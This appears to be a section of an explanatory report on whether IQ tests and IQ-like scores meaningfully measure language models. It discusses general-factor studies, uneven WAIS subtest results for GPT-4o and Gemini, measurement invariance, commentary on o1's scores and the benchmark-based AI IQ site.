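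A model that is good at one thing is usually good at others, apparently more reliably than a person is. Some of the strength of these correlations comes from the tests, though. Long tests have less noise, which raises correlations, and the median test in Ilić and Gignac's set had 300 questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also all verbal, and people's scores on the verbal parts of the WAIS correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also treats its 75 percent figure partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

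A bigger problem with treating models as a population is that developers build each model to beat the last one, so newer models tend to outscore older ones on everything. That alone would produce a strong general factor. Krakauer adjusted for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the general factor's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent. A model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark therefore still tends to beat them on the rest, although 19 models is a small sample.

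Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when o1 introduced long reasoning. The drop is very weak evidence because the later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models would typically produce a leading factor that accounts for about as much of the variation. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm the decline.

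The main gap for Lott's scores is that Ilić and Gignac used no matrix puzzles, and Krakauer's five core benchmarks test knowledge, maths, science and programming. Psychologists regard matrix puzzles as a good measure of people's ability to reason about new problems, but it is an open question whether they also measure the general factor in models. Lott could help answer it by checking whether, among models released within a few months of one another, those with higher offline scores also do better at programming or real office work.

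Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor is intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new kinds of problem, or achievement, meaning skill that a model has built up in training. They lean towards neither and call it "artificial general ability". A practice effect on matrix puzzles would count as achievement.

### What a clinical IQ test found

A strong general factor doesn't mean a model is equally good at everything. If every model were 80 points worse with pictures than with words, the two scores could still correlate perfectly.

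The first results on the WAIS suggested this kind of imbalance. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* (2023), the psychologist Eka Roivainen reported that ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155, based on five subtests. Yet it couldn't answer the riddle "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?", which a person with that score would rarely miss. Roivainen concluded that IQ tests alone cannot measure some aspects of intelligence. The riddle shows that a chatbot can get a high score without an ability that accompanies such a score in people, though one failure from 2023 is not evidence about current models.

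In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven models' abilities are. They adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) for six models from 2023 and 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. All six models did very well on working memory, and five scored between 136 and 145 on verbal comprehension. On perceptual reasoning, which includes matrix puzzles, five scored between 50 and 58, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.

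GPT-4o was one of the six. With the TrackingAI scores that CryptoSlate reported in April 2025, it has five results on the IQ scale:

| Test | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| WAIS-IV working memory | 150 |
| WAIS-IV verbal comprehension | 141 |
| Public test | 95 |
| Offline test | 64 |
| WAIS-IV perceptual reasoning | 58 |

GPT-4o's verbal and perceptual scores are 83 points apart. If two scores correlate at 0.5 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 points, so fewer than one person in ten million should have a gap this large. A reader couldn't guess the other scores on the list from any one of them.

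These are old models, and the imbalance has since shrunk. The WAIS-IV was already too easy for them in some areas and too hard in others, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote their own, longer set of tests and gave it to six versions of Google's Gemini. Three of the six are enough to show the change, in percent correct:

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
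| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Similar puzzles as pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the last of these abilities as largely stagnant, which seems too pessimistic given that it rose from 53 to 80 percent, mostly after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their other main finding, that models reason much better about algebra in words than in pictures, held for the earlier versions but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new tests can't show how these models compare with people, because the researchers set the scale using other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80 percent on visual patterns could be above or below what an average adult would get.

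### Whether a puzzle measures the same thing in a model

To compare a model with a person, the test has to measure the same ability in both, on the same scale. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, treats it as a necessary condition for any such comparison. In its usual form, it starts from a simple description of how a test-taker does on question i:

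score on question i = aᵢ + bᵢ × ability + noise

Here *a* is how easy the question is for reasons other than the ability, and *b* is how much the ability helps. Measurement invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same for people and models. If either one differs between the two groups, a model and a person can get the same score with very different levels of ability.

Digit Span, a WAIS subtest, doesn't measure memory in a language model the way it does in a person. The examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. The person has to remember the digits because the sounds are gone once the examiner has spoken, but a model has them in its prompt and can copy them. Roivainen left the subtest out in 2023 because he thought ChatGPT had nothing equivalent to human short-term memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues included it, and all six models got the highest possible score. That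 result may still be useful to someone who wants digits copied accurately.

Matrix puzzles have a milder version of the same problem. A person has to notice the relevant features and keep several possible rules in mind under a time limit. A model that works from a description is given the features, and it can write out possible rules and check each one against the grid. A puzzle that is hard for people because it requires remembering a lot may be easy for the model. The opposite can happen with a puzzle that depends on seeing how two shapes overlap.

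Lott could use the answers he has already collected to test whether the puzzles are difficult for a model in much the same way as they are for people. They probably are if the model's mistakes are mostly near the end of the public test, where people also struggle most. If the model instead fails question 4 and solves question 34, the puzzles are difficult for it in a different way, and its total score is a poor basis for comparison with a person's.

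The best evidence that human tests can fail on models comes from personality and attitude questionnaires. Many of these ask about a trait in both directions, for example with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found that the models tended to agree with both. The correlation between the two kinds of statement was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on a standard personality test, in which models showed the same tendency to agree and their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people's.

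A habit of agreeing can't raise a score on matrix puzzles, which have one right answer each. So the questionnaire results don't show that measurement invariance fails for Lott's tests, only that someone has to check it. Some uses may also not require the strict condition. *GYROval* notes that researchers who compare human cultures disagree about whether to insist on it. Under a weaker form, only b has to match. A 10-point gain by a model would then represent as much extra ability as a 10-point gap between two people, but a score of 100 would still not mean that the model was as able as the average person.

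### Mowshowitz on o1's score

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, commented on Lott's results in September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1. He believed the offline result much more than the public one, because a jump of about 30 points, to around 120, seemed implausible to him and didn't fit the other evidence about the model. He suspected that even if o1 had never seen the questions, it had practised on very similar ones, since he regarded this kind of pattern matching as a skill. He also pointed out that doing well on an IQ test is not the same as being intelligent, and that a person with much more time to think would score higher too.

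His wider argument was that every mind, human or artificial, has some "raw G", to which it adds knowledge, experience, tools and time. In his view, o1 had about as much raw G as GPT-4o but did better on logic because it had better tools and more time. He expected no real increase in raw G until GPT-5 or something similar.

Later scores support his preference for the offline result. Even o1 Pro, a stronger version of the model, scored only 107 offline, although the offline and public scales may not match. But the improvement he doubted soon appeared on the offline test too, first with o3 and then with GPT-5.6.

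The idea of raw G is harder to assess. GPT-4o scored 43 points lower than o1 Pro on the offline test. If the two models had the same raw G, then tools and time accounted for the whole difference, and the offline test mostly measures those. Mowshowitz's claim could still be true, but only if Lott's scores barely measure raw G.

Reasoning is also probably more than a tool added to an unchanged model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach o1 to think productively in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. The model had therefore learned something, as well as getting more time. The gain wasn't limited to puzzles either. On Krakauer's general factor, scaled so that the weakest model in the sample gets 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-4o scored 86 and an early version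 of o1 scored 100. Most of the benchmarks behind that factor are in maths, science and programming, where Mowshowitz already accepted that o1 was better, so this is only modest evidence against him.

He was more relaxed about the comparison in a later post, *o1 Turns Pro*. He wrote that comparing o1 with GPT-4o was "cheating, in a sense", because o1 used more computing power, but that "progress is progress". He was discussing benchmarks in general. If he has written about Lott's scores again, the comment is hard to find.

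The same goes for Marginal Revolution, the economics blog that Tyler Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok. Cowen praised o1 for its economics. Econlib quotes him calling it "a very good economist" and challenging readers to stump it. In OpenAI's *Tyler Cowen* (2024), a promotional page from the day of the release, he says that, as far as he could tell, it had a good answer to any economics question. He doesn't mention an IQ score in either remark, so neither is an endorsement of Lott's.

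### Whether a "fake machine IQ" is useful

A table that gave GPT-4o an IQ of about 115 led to an argument on an internet forum. One critic objected that calling the number an IQ amounts to saying that the model is comparable to a person with an IQ of 115, which made no sense to the critic because language models don't have humanlike profiles of ability. The table's defender agreed that GPT-4o was not equivalent to such a person and was happy to call the number "fake machine IQ" instead. He cared about the number's continued rise. Each new OpenAI model scored higher and was also better at practical things that mattered to him, and he thought time and computing power predicted both improvements.

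The critic replied that models might keep reaching top scores on benchmarks without gaining what matters, such as general reasoning or the ability to act on their own. There is a precedent from 2003, when a fairly simple computer program did about as well as the average person on several IQ tests but was no use for anything else.

The defender's case depends only on a correlation between the score and other abilities across models. The studies of a general factor support that for benchmarks in general, if not for matrix puzzles in particular. But his own evidence is weaker than he thought, because any two things that rise over time will correlate. Krakauer's comparison of models with others from the same period is a better test, and the general factor still appeared.

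To refute the critic's objection to the label, someone would have to show measurement invariance between people and models, and GPT-4o's five scores make that look unlikely for models of its generation. A rising score can therefore be a reasonable sign of progress even though "115" is a misleading description of any particular model. The score is useful for comparing this year's model with last year's, but not for deciding whether to give a model the work of an employee with that IQ. That decision requires trying the model on the work.

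### An IQ without an IQ test

The site AI IQ goes further and dispenses with the IQ test. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that its creator, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, had given estimated IQs to more than 50 models. He takes their results on 12 AI benchmarks, sorts the benchmarks into four groups and converts each result to an IQ. The final score is a plain average:

IQ = ¼ × (abstract reasoning + mathematics + programming + academic knowledge)

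The difficult step is converting benchmark results to IQ scores, which Shea does with curves he set by hand rather than a norm sample. The curves have lower maximum scores for benchmarks he considers easy or prone to contamination. A model needs results in at least two of the four groups, and missing benchmarks lower its score. The site shows the shape of each curve but not its exact formula, and one critic complained that it never fully explains how Shea drew or checked the curves.

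In May 2026, GPT-5.5 led AI IQ with a score of about 136. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on TrackingAI's public test. This difference doesn't mean either score is wrong, because AI IQ summarises maths, code and science, while TrackingAI's test covers only matrix puzzles.

AI IQ's best scores rose by about 60 points in 30 months, or 2 points a month, the same average rate as on the public test. This match is weak evidence that either rate is right, because steeper curves would have produced a faster rise in AI IQ's scores from the same benchmark results. The starting point depends just as much on Shea's judgement. He puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 75 in October 2023, while Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave it 136 for verbal comprehension and 50 for perceptual reasoning.

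AI IQ covers a wider range of abilities than TrackingAI, as a good human IQ test would, and includes programming tasks that resemble paid work, so it is probably a better guide to which model is more useful. But its scale has no connection to how people perform. Shea couldn't easily add one by testing ordinary adults, because nearly all of them would do no better than guessing on the research-level mathematics and doctoral-level science in his benchmarks.
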